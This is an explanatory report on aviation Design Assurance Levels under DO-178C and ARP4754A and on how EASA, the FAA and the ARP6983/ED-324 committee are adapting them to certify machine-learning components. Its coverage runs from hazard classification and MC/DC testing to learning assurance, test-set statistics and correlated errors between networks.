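# Aviation Design Assurance Levels as a model for risk-tiered AI assurance

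## How does an aircraft component get its assurance level, and what does the level require?

A Design Assurance Level (DAL) is one of five grades, A to E, that determine how much evidence a developer must produce before an aviation regulator accepts aircraft software or electronics. Level A is the strictest, and Level E has no requirements. The grade depends on how much harm a malfunction could do, so software behind the pilots' main displays gets far more scrutiny than software that plays films for passengers. Aviation regulators are now extending the scheme to machine learning, and people designing assurance for AI in other industries have proposed similar tiers.

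Three industry documents set out this process. ARP4761A, from the engineering body SAE International, covers safety assessment, which means finding the ways an aircraft can fail and judging how bad each would be. ARP4754A covers the development of aircraft and their systems, including the rules for assigning levels. SAE released its successor, ARP4754B, in December 2023, and the core principles carry over, according to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*. DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE finished in 2011, lists what software developers must show once the level is assigned. A companion, DO-254, does the same for electronic hardware. "DAL" refers to both ARP4754's "development assurance level" and DO-178C's "software level".

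### Severity and probability

The scheme starts from failure conditions, which are the effects of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on its safety rule for large aeroplanes, defines five of them and gives each a probability target.

| Failure condition | Effect | Target, average per flight hour | DAL |
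|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra workload, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
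| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or extra workload | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | E |

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition comes from Concorde. According to the FAA, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents in the 1960s at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹.

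The FAA treats 10⁻⁹ as an approximate limit. A design whose calculated probability is three times higher can still pass, and even one that meets the limit can fail if experience indicates that the condition does occur. Whatever the calculation shows, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition.

These targets apply to the failure conditions of systems. The scheme doesn't require Level A software to fail less than once in a billion hours, though vendors often print 10⁻⁹ beside "Level A" in summary tables as if it did. Numerical failure rates suit hardware because parts break more or less at random and manufacturers can measure how often. Software fails because it contains mistakes, and a mistake gives the same wrong output every time the conditions that trigger it occur.

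Engineers used to find such mistakes by testing everything. The FAA accepts that this is impossible or impractical for complex or highly integrated systems, and allows "development assurance" instead. This is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. The more severe the possible effects, the more rigorous that work must be. In comments that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published on a 2016 rule proposal, Airbus argued that assigning a level is not itself a safety objective.

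### A worked assignment

The attitude display, for example, shows pilots the aircraft's pitch and roll. In cloud, they have little else to judge by when working out which way is up.

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. For each function of the aircraft, they work out what would happen if it stopped or went wrong, without yet considering how it will be built. For the display of attitude, the possible failures include losing one display, losing all of them, one display showing a wrong value, and both pilots' displays showing the same wrong value with no warning. The crew will notice a lost display, and they can check a single wrong one against the other display and the standby instrument. But if both displays show the same wrong value, their agreement gives the crew no reason to doubt them, and the pilots may follow them into a dive.

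The FAA normally expects the analysts to assume instrument weather with a probability of 1, since the aeroplane is designed for it, so they can't lower the severity because most flying happens in clear air. They therefore class misleading attitude on both displays as catastrophic. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) rates an erroneous pitch angle the same way in an illustrative hazard table for an autonomous aircraft. The catastrophic classification sets the function development assurance level (FDAL), the level of the function as a whole, at A.

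Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* describes the next step as the preliminary system safety assessment, in which engineers assess proposed architectures against the hazards and allocate levels within them. Suppose a display computer draws the attitude, while a separate monitor compares the picture with an independent sensor and flags any mismatch. The pilots then see a misleading attitude without warning only if the display computer shows the wrong attitude and the monitor misses it. Together they form a "functional failure set", which *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), a talk at the FAA's Software & AEH Conference, defines as the member or group of members whose anomalous behaviour leads to the top-level failure condition.

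For random hardware faults, the analyst multiplies. If the display hardware produces a wrong picture once in a million hours, and there is one chance in a thousand that the monitor has already failed unnoticed, the combination comes out at 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA uses these same figures to illustrate a pair of failures. Software mistakes have no term in that product. They enter through the levels, and ARP4754A gives two options for a catastrophic condition with independent members:

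- One member is at Level A, and the others are no lower than C.
- Two members are at Level B, and any others are no lower than C.

Under both options, each member must also meet the level required by its own worst effect. The first option suits this design well. The FAA expects applicants to class the loss of a failure warning as major unless they can show otherwise, and major corresponds to C. So the display gets A and the monitor gets C. Under the second option both get B, which is acceptable only if a display fault is no worse than hazardous while the monitor is working.

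The reduction depends entirely on independence. Two display computers running the same program get no credit for protecting against a programming mistake, because the mistake affects both at once. Under the FAA's definition, failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent count as a single failure, and no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic. The applicant therefore has to look for shared causes in the specification, design, installation and maintenance as well as in the wiring. If both teams misread a requirement in the same way, that would defeat the design just as a shared power supply would.

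Last, each piece of software and hardware receives an item development assurance level (IDAL). In the first option, the items that draw the attitude receive level A and those that monitor it receive level C. Patmos Engineering's *ARP 4754A Introduction* explains that the IDAL determines which parts of DO-178C and DO-254 the developers must satisfy.

### What DO-178C asks for at each level

DO-178C sets a list of objectives for each level. An objective is a result the developer must show, such as that the source code complies with its requirements. The document also describes activities for meeting the objectives, but an applicant may propose others, so the choice of method is largely the developer's. For that reason, *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study that reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C, leaves out activities almost entirely.

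| Level | Objectives | With independence (two published counts) | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 or 33 | MC/DC |
| B | 69 | 18 or 21 | Decision |
| C | 62 | 5 or 8 | Statement |
| D | 26 | 2 or 5 | None |
| E | 0 | 0 | None |

"With independence" means that someone other than the author checks the result. The two published counts of objectives that require independence differ by three at every level. Both rise by thirteen between C and B, which matches the thirteen items that Holloway and Graydon list as newly needing independence at B. The higher count most likely includes the three objectives on liaison with the certification authority, which are the same from D to A. The lower count is probably right, because those three objectives concern agreeing a plan with the regulator and submitting evidence, where an independent check makes little sense.

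The biggest jump in the table is from D to C. At Level D, developers show mainly that the high-level requirements faithfully reflect what the system designers asked for, and that the finished program satisfies them and copes with abnormal inputs. They must also do some planning, configuration control and quality assurance. At Level C, developers must also write detailed low-level requirements, check the source code against them, check the software architecture against the high-level requirements, and follow written standards. At Level C and above, each requirement can therefore be traced to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check it and the results of those tests. Durand and colleagues point out that this tracing works in both directions, since it also shows that the program contains no extraneous code.

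Level B adds seven objectives to Level C. Three concern compatibility with the computer that will run the software, three concern whether the low-level requirements, software architecture and source code are verifiable, and one is decision coverage. Level A adds only two more, MC/DC and a check on any machine code that the compiler produced without a counterpart in the source. It also requires a second person to check about a dozen more results than Level B does, so the number of added objectives understates the difference between the two levels.

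Structural coverage needs some explaining. Developers write their tests from the requirements, run them, and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there. (It says little about a neural network, whose behaviour lies in its learned numbers and not in branches of code.)

Suppose a warning should sound when the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up, or when the pilot is pressing the test button. Statement coverage, the Level C measure, requires the tests to execute every line, and one test in which the warning sounds may do that. Decision coverage, for Level B, requires the whole condition to come out both true and false, which takes two tests. The button can stay unpressed in both, so code that left out the button altogether would still pass.

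Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes that gap. The tests must show that each condition can by itself change the outcome, and here four are enough:

| Test | A (low) | B (gear up) | C (button) | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | sounds |
| 2 | false | true | false | silent |
| 3 | true | false | false | silent |
| 4 | true | false | true | sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. Trying every combination would take eight tests. With ten conditions, MC/DC can take as few as 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

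### Why no level asks for a failure rate

None of the 71 objectives requires a measured failure rate. Under DO-178C, a level does not imply a failure rate, so an analyst may not use 10⁻⁹ in a calculation as the failure rate of Level A software.

Testing alone would take too long to show that a program fails less than once per billion hours. If a program fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To conclude with 95% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tester has to run the program without failure for so long that a program failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of lasting as long. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ, or about 3 billion hours. That is roughly 340,000 years on one test rig, or 340 years on a thousand. Fixing a bug along the way produces a different program, so strictly, the test has to start again.

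Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this case in 1993, and so did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. Littlewood and Strigini added a rule of thumb. If a program has run for T hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about its reliability, it has about an even chance of running another T hours without failing.

By the same calculation, demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the target for major failure conditions, takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred rigs could complete in about four months. Direct measurement is therefore feasible for moderate risks, provided that the test inputs resemble real flight. It is not feasible for failures with the worst consequences, where the scheme relies on evidence about how people built and checked the software.

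### Is evidence about process good enough?

The obvious objection is that this approach substitutes evidence of careful work for evidence of a low failure rate. Meeting the 71 objectives for Level A does not show that a program fails less often than one that met the 62 for Level C, let alone ten thousand times less often, which is the difference between the failure-rate targets associated with the two levels.

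Holloway and Graydon give the best available answer, because they write out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. The argument is roughly that a separate safety process has produced system requirements that, if met, keep the aircraft acceptably safe. The high-level software requirements faithfully refine those system requirements, and the finished program satisfies the high-level requirements. The program therefore performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. The argument doesn't involve a failure rate. It is an argument that the software is correct, and correctness provides safety only because the separate process has already built safety into the requirements.

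Much of the remaining work, including planning, configuration control, test coverage and independent checks, belongs to a second argument about how much confidence the first one deserves. Levels A and B differ only in this second argument, so a Level A developer has better grounds for making the same claim about the program as a Level B developer.

Confidence that a program has no dangerous faults does bear on its reliability. A program without such faults never fails dangerously, so someone who is 99% sure that none remain can be at least 99% sure, without a billion-hour test, that the fleet will complete its lifetime with no dangerous failure. But DO-178C does not give a figure for this confidence at any level.

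The reconstruction also exposes two weaknesses. First, DO-178C relies on the system requirements being safe. If they call for something dangerous, a developer who follows the standard may well implement it correctly, which is close to what happened in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Second, the reasons for most objectives are missing. Holloway and Graydon often found no stated explanation of why a given set of objectives is enough, and had to insert a placeholder saying that meeting them suffices. They report that the committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed but agreed little about why, and least of all about why an objective belonged at one level and not another. This is a problem for a scheme meant to match effort to severity. Although the individual practices have a clear enough logic, as the warning example shows for MC/DC, the grading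 rests much more on the committee's collective judgement.

Defenders can also point to the service record. The FAA has kept the Concorde-era probability values because it judges from service experience that the safety achieved with them, together with fail-safe design and engineering judgement, remains acceptable. This is real evidence, and most fields proposing risk tiers have nothing comparable. But it covers whole aircraft systems, with their redundancy, trained crews and scheduled maintenance, so it can't isolate what the software levels contributed. That contribution is hard to measure under the scheme because no airline flies a fleet with primary flight controls built to Level D for comparison.

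## How do aviation regulators and standards bodies apply the levels to machine learning?

Regulators are keeping the five levels for machine learning but changing the evidence developers must produce at each one. So far they accept learned components only at the lower levels. The main European text is EASA's *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose second issue came out in March 2024. It is not binding, but the terms of reference for EASA's current rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, make it the basis for the new rules.

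### From code to data

From Level C upwards, DO-178C requires developers to trace requirements to code, but this does not work for a neural network. The network's behaviour lies mostly in its weights, the numbers that a training algorithm adjusts to fit examples, and nobody writes a requirement for each weight. EASA therefore asks for evidence about the data and the training, which it calls "learning assurance". The definition closely follows the one for development assurance, except that developers must find and correct errors in a data-driven learning process. The result must also generalise (perform well on new data) and be robust (continue to work in adverse conditions).

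Learning assurance applies to an ML constituent, a bounded set of hardware and software that contains at least one trained model and the conventional processing around it. One EASA use case, from a project with the Swiss company Daedalean, is a visual landing guidance system in which a neural network finds the runway in a camera image. The constituent would include the network, the software that prepares the image, and the software that turns the network's output into a usable position. A conventional display of the result would stay under the existing standards.

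Engineers often picture ordinary development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA adds another V for data and training, which makes a W. For landing guidance, the steps would run roughly as follows:

1. The developers write down what the constituent must do and how well. They define its operational design domain (ODD), which might cover the types of runway, the angle and distance of approach, the light and the weather. They also set quality requirements for the data.
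2. They collect and label images that represent the ODD, and divide them into three separate sets. The training and validation sets serve during training, and the test set is for checking the finished model.
3. They choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the measure of error that training should reduce. They also set acceptable levels of performance, and then they train the model.
4. They measure the trained model's performance on the test set. They check that its output stays stable across the whole ODD and that it copes with adverse conditions, such as glare. This completes the V for data and training.
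5. They convert the model into a version that can run on the aircraft's computer. If they round its weights or prune parts of the network to make it smaller, they must assess how that affects its behaviour. The code that runs the model goes through ordinary development assurance.
6. They repeat the checks of performance, stability and robustness on the aircraft version, and then test the whole constituent against its requirements.

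Step 6 involves repetition because developers train models on powerful computers, with languages and tools that may be unsuitable for aircraft, and moving a model to a small avionics computer can introduce subtle differences. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) add in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that developers cannot confirm a faithful conversion by examining the software and hardware items one at a time, so they have to check it after putting the items together. The three work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace.

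The ODD determines which data the developers need and which inputs the system should treat as unfamiliar in flight. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a procedure for writing an ODD that follows EASA's W-shaped process. The paper applies the procedure to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data, and the resulting ODD was more detailed than others for the same use.

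EASA accepts that some applicants won't meet every objective on learning assurance and explainability. They may then have to add protection, such as a monitor that shuts off the learned function and hands over to a conventional backup. This protection can compensate only for gaps in those two areas, not for an incomplete safety assessment.

### Harm and authority

EASA's table contains 130 objectives, compared with 71 for Level A in DO-178C, but its scope is much wider. Forty-four of the 130 concern human factors, and others cover ethics, information security and data protection. Two scales determine which objectives apply.

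One is the ordinary assurance level. At each level an objective has one of three settings: the applicant should satisfy it with independence, should satisfy it without that condition, or may choose whether to satisfy it. Between DAL C and DAL D, four of the objectives appear to change like this:

| Objective | DAL C | DAL D |
|---|---|---|
| LM-09: evaluate the trained model on the test set | Mandatory | Mandatory |
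| LM-13: verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| LM-04: provide quantifiable generalisation bounds | Mandatory | Optional |
| LM-11: analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Mandatory | Optional |

A generalisation bound is a statistical limit on how much worse the model may perform on unseen data than on the data used to assess it. So at D a developer has to report how well the model did on the test images, and at C must also state how far its performance on other images could fall short of that. EASA restricts unsupervised learning models to D partly because methods for producing these bounds are immature. This supports the above reading of LM-04, since the restriction makes most sense if D does not require the bounds.

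The other scale is the EASA AI Level, which measures how much authority the system has. At AI Level 1 it may inform or advise, but a person makes every decision and carries out every action. At AI Level 2 it can select and carry out actions itself while a person oversees it and can override it. At AI Level 3 it has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely (3A) or plays no part (3B). Some objectives apply from Level 1A upwards, and others only from 1B, 2A or 2B. EASA expects AI Level 3 to require additional objectives.

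EASA treats the AI Level as largely independent of the DAL and notes that a system at 1A, the lowest grade in Issue 2, could be safety-critical. A system that only advises is therefore not necessarily safer than one that acts. The attitude display, for instance, only shows information, yet it can need DAL A. A neural network that estimated the attitude for it would be at both AI Level 1 and DAL A.

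The same applies to landing guidance. On a clear day, a pilot who can see the runway can ignore a wrong indication. If pilots relied on the guidance in poor visibility, the same error close to the ground could be catastrophic. The DAL would therefore differ between the two cases, even though the software and its AI Level would be the same.

### The initial limits

EASA does not yet accept machine learning at every level. It does not allow items at IDAL A or B in an ML constituent built with supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as images with the runway already marked. For unsupervised learning, in which the model looks for patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only items at IDAL D. Issue 2 defers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EASA set these limits because it has little operational experience with the guidance,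 and because there is no accepted way yet to meet several of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It plans to revisit the limits as experience grows.

EASA also forbids any reduction of the assurance level for items inside an ML constituent. Without that rule, applicants could easily get around the limits. Under ARP4754A, an applicant can assign level A to an independent monitor and level C to the display computer, provided that a display fault is no worse than major while the monitor works. The applicant could then run a neural network in the display computer at level C, inside a function whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA's rule appears to prevent this. Bezzecchi and colleagues read it in much the same way, as giving a learned component no credit for being one part of a larger system. A monitor can still make the system safer, but it doesn't lower the level the network must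 meet.

### The joint industry standard

US and European regulators both accept DO-178C, so a manufacturer can largely build one body of software evidence for both. G-34/WG-114, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, has been developing an equivalent for machine learning since 2019. Its draft standard, ARP6983/ED-324, would fit between ARP4754B at the system level and DO-178C and DO-254 at the item level. The draft shares EASA's main concepts, including the ML constituent, learning assurance and the W-shaped development process.

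SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, describes the first issue of the standard. This issue covers only offline supervised learning, so the model does not change in service. Developers cannot use it if the hazard assessment calls for a level above DAL C, or above the corresponding grades for air traffic management, AL 3 and SWAL 2. It also leaves out human factors and information security. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on even initial guidance for DAL A or B.

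The draft and EASA's concept paper have the same ceiling for supervised learning on aircraft, but not for systems on the ground:

| Highest level accepted | Aircraft | Air traffic management |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Issue 2, supervised learning | DAL C | AL 4, SWAL 3 |
| EASA Issue 2, unsupervised learning | DAL D | AL 5, SWAL 4 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 draft, supervised learning | DAL C | AL 3, SWAL 2 |

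EASA accepts supervised learning at DAL C but excludes it at AL 3 and SWAL 2, even though its objectives table puts all three levels in a single column, as if they were equivalent. EASA gives the same reasons for all three levels, so they don't explain the difference. A supplier of air traffic software could therefore follow the joint standard at SWAL 2 and still have software that EASA won't accept.

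The meaning of "correct" also shifts in the committee's slides. The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which sounds like DO-178C, but it also equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. A network that misplaces the runway in one image out of many may still be "correct" in the committee's sense if its errors stay within the agreed threshold, whereas a conventional program that gives a wrong answer to an input covered by its requirements has a mistake in it.

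The standard is behind schedule. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for that June. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A report on handling reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The delay matters for European law because EASA wants to use the standard in its rulemaking. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA had already worried that the standard would arrive too late.

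### European rules since 2024

The rulemaking responds to the EU's AI Act, a general law that also requires changes to aviation rules. EASA issued its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets out a general framework and covers data-driven systems at AI Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A second NPA, planned for 2026, is meant to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. The comment period for the first closed in March 2026. As of September 2026, EASA had published neither its responses to the comments nor the second proposal, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

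EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for its *Navigating the Runway*, that the NPA's framework initially limits the criticality of AI systems and rules out continuous learning in safety-related ones. Since EASA is basing the rules on Issue 2, the limit for supervised learning on aircraft is probably still DAL C. EASA also said the framework classifies systems by their authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion. This shifts the emphasis from the ordinary scheme, in which the severity of a failure sets the level.

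In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It extends the guidance to AI Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge rather than learning from data. Adding AI Level 3 gives systems more authority but does not necessarily allow them in functions with a higher DAL.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters, EASA proposes a "net safety benefit" credit that could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a set floor, and a dedicated EASA board would judge each case.

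This would be a considerable departure from the existing scheme, which considers only the harm a failure could do, not the harm the system prevents. There is a reasonable case for it, since a traffic detector that occasionally misses an aircraft may still prevent collisions that pilots alone would not, and demanding too much evidence could keep it out of the cockpit. But while an applicant can usually estimate the harm of a failure by reasoning about the aircraft, estimating the accidents a new system would prevent means predicting how crews will use it, including how much they will relax once they have it. The change might also weaken the ceiling. If a function that needs B could drop to C, a learned component might become acceptable for it, depending on how EASA combines the two rules.

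### The American approach

The FAA has started with individual projects rather than general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance as a set of principles, with no detailed certification rules yet. Under the roadmap, applicants should use existing safety processes unless those are clearly inadequate, and should begin with less critical functions, such as advisory ones at DAL D. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights can provide early experience. The roadmap also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The first approvals will cover only learned AI.

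Where a design raises new questions, the FAA and the applicant settle them in an "issue paper", which records how the applicant will show compliance. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, used this process for a compact neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins chose a DAL D function so that it and the FAA could work out the new kinds of evidence without much risk. It gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its ODD, and the training data and process, along with test results. The FAA approved an issue paper setting out how the network could meet the requirements. It did not relax those requirements even though the network was only one part of a larger piece of software.

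The FAA also has a more basic disagreement with the draft joint standard, which in its view concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they end up with. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. For landing guidance, that would mean showing:

- how closely the computed runway position matches the reference data
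- how the model behaves both inside and outside its ODD
- how much error to expect on new approaches
- how much statistical confidence the output deserves
- how far a small change in the image moves the answer
- whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs

The FAA can consistently accept DO-178C and object to process evidence for machine learning, because good process tells you less about a model when no one can trace a requirement to an individual weight. Measurement is also more practical at the levels now open to machine learning than at Level A. The FAA and EASA differ mainly in emphasis, since several of EASA's objectives also call for direct measurement of the model. Even so, Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that manufacturers may have to certify the same component twice if the agencies don't agree on a common process. Bezzecchi and colleagues have an interest in the matter,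 since their employers would bear some of the cost, but their concern is plausible for a small advisory function whose benefits might not justify two certification projects.

### Has anyone certified a learned component?

Collins's issue paper is the clearest regulatory milestone, but it is only an agreement on how to show compliance, and a product still needs its own approval. In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that the likely candidates were systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

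Neither agency appears to have announced a certified ML component for an aircraft by September 2026. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) lists its guidance, proposed rules and research on AI but no approvals. It describes assistance to aircrew as something industry is exploring. DAL D therefore seems to be the highest level at which a regulator has publicly agreed how an airborne neural network can show compliance. This is one level below the maximum in both EASA's concept paper and the joint draft.

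## Where do learned components fail to fit the scheme?

Regulators do not yet accept machine learning at DAL A or B, largely because some of the evidence DO-178C requires is impossible to produce for a trained network. Other required evidence is so easy to produce that it means little. Substitutes exist for both kinds, but most work better at DAL D than at higher levels.

### Requirements and traceability

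Developers cannot trace requirements to a network's weights the way they trace them to code. Durand and colleagues point out that a model often has millions of parameters and that different subsets matter for different inputs. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to map trained weights to functions.

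The requirements are also incomplete. Developers can specify how accurately a detector must locate the corners of a runway, but they can't write down which arrangements of pixels count as a runway. If they could, they might not need a learned component. Training images take the place of that definition, so developers now write requirements for the images.

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) show how this works for a system that reads airport signs through a camera. They required images from three American airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, with three bands each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. They tagged each image with the requirements it served, and their software collected the tags in a matrix that a reviewer can use to go from a requirement to its images and back.

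This traceability is weaker than the original. The matrix lists 48 images with snow, but that doesn't show what the network learned about snow. Meeting each requirement separately also doesn't cover the conditions in combination. The bands and categories form 1,296 combinations, and the matrix lists 552 images, so at least 744 combinations have no image. *Data-centric ODD Characterization for ML-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes a method from the car industry that divides an ODD into small regions and ties each to its own validation tests, which would at least show engineers where the gaps are.

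Experts still have to judge whether a dataset is complete. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) covers a two-year project in which Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for practical ways to meet EASA's hardest objectives. The team identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. None of the tools it tried could isolate even a subset of these factors, but the team found many of the tools useful for organising an expert's assessment.

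Some researchers instead try to work out what a network's internal parts compute. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) does this for a model that locates runways. The paper acknowledges that deep networks still can't be fully explained, and that assurance in practice often consists mainly of testing on data held back from training.

### Structural coverage

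A typical network layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and replaces negative numbers with zero. The program runs the same few lines for every layer, whatever the input, so one test can execute all of them. Dmitriev and colleagues quote a finding from the work on DeepXplore, a 2017 testing tool, that a single random input achieved 100% code coverage. MC/DC is no more informative, because the code contains hardly any decisions.

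DeepXplore proposed replacing code coverage with "neuron coverage", the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. Other researchers produced many variants, but the idea is now mainly of historical interest. In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage led to better tests, and found that test sets with higher coverage detected fewer defects and contained less natural inputs. The analogy with code is also weak, because a neuron has no single job that a test could confirm and may be active for both right and wrong answers.

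A better substitute for structural coverage is to measure how well the tests cover the operational design domain (ODD). Durand and colleagues sample operating conditions, such as weather and distance from the runway, rather than pixel values. This shows whether the tests cover the intended conditions, but it doesn't expose behaviour that nobody asked for, which structural coverage is also meant to do. When Dmitriev and colleagues compared DO-178C with EASA's 2023 guidance, they found no EASA objective corresponding to statement coverage.

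### How many test images are enough?

If a network's internals reveal so little, its measured performance has to carry more of the argument. Suppose the model is fixed and testers draw n images independently from the conditions it will meet in service. Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of the measured error rate differing from the true one by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to δ, the accepted chance of being wrong, gives:

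n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the formula becomes n ≈ 1.84/ε². The table compares this with a simpler test in which the model must make no errors.

| Error rate or margin | Images to measure the rate within this margin (Hoeffding) | Error-free images to show the rate is below this value |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 18,000 | 300 |
| 10⁻³ | 1.8 million | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 18 billion | 300,000 |

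The last column uses the formula 3/p from *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021), the same rule used for failure-free hours of conventional software. Hoeffding's inequality needs far more images because it covers every possible error rate, including rates near one half, where results vary most. Tighter bounds exist for rare errors, and some of them allow a few mistakes. The error-free test needs relatively few images, but a model is likely to pass only if its true error rate is well below the target.

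These figures depend on three assumptions, one of which is that the model is fixed before the test. If developers use the results to choose between models, the calculation is no longer valid. Durand and colleagues therefore propose that a separate team keep the test images and tell developers only the general characteristics of any failures.

The images must also be independent, but consecutive frames from one landing look much alike. Durand and colleagues had 3,488 real test images from nine flights. If every image is independent, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured error rate within 2.3 percentage points of the true one. If only the flights are independent, the margin is 45 points. The right margin is somewhere between the two, and the number of images alone isn't enough to determine where.

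Finally, the test images must match the conditions in which the model will operate. Adding more summer images to the test does not show how often the model fails in snow, and results on simulated images do not establish how it performs with a real camera.

Other generalisation bounds use properties of the model, such as its complexity. The MLEAP team, working for EASA, found that some of these bounds gave precise results for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. EASA appears to require quantifiable bounds at DAL C, so an applicant with a deep vision network will probably have to rely on held-out test data.

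### From errors to failures

A system's failure rate per flight hour depends on whether the network's errors cluster, as well as on its error rate per image. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second during a three-minute approach, or 1,800 in all, and the network is wrong on one image in a thousand. If the errors are scattered at random, each approach contains about two wrong images, and software that tracks the runway from frame to frame can filter them out. If all the errors instead fall in one approach in a thousand, when low sun hides the runway throughout, the system fails on that approach, even though the error rate per image is the same.

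To get a rate per flight hour, engineers also need to know how often the aircraft makes an approach, how often a monitor catches the fault, and which errors are large enough to matter.

Error rates per approach and per image are easy to confuse. Durand and colleagues set a target of 10⁻⁴ failures per approach for their runway detector and estimated its failure probability in simulation at 5.8 × 10⁻³. But they sampled single positions along the approach, so their estimate seems closer to an error rate per image. They had stopped the calculation early to illustrate what an applicant might do after missing a target. They suggested, for example, using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it performed better.

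They also advise against retraining directly on the test images that the model got wrong, because the model might simply learn those images. In ordinary software, a developer who finds a failed test corrects the fault and runs the test again. Developers of a network can lower its error rate, but they usually can't fix one particular error without changing anything else.

Someone therefore has to decide how many errors are acceptable. The MLEAP project aimed for a word error rate of 10% in transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions, and 95% accuracy in finding damage on aircraft. The team also asked how the other 5%, the errors, would be distributed, which matters a great deal if they include most of the serious damage. DO-178C avoids such questions for conventional software, but they are unavoidable with machine learning. Testing to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ is impractical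 for both.

### Do networks fail together?

Redundancy is the usual answer to an unreliable component. Gottschalk and colleagues show that if two networks are each wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability about ρp + p². With p = 10⁻³ and no correlation, this probability is one in a million. With a correlation of 0.6, it is about 600 in a million, so the second network removes less than half of the risk.

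Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation for pairs of small image classifiers:

| Task | Same training data | Separate training data |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwritten letters) | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 0.73 | 0.65 |

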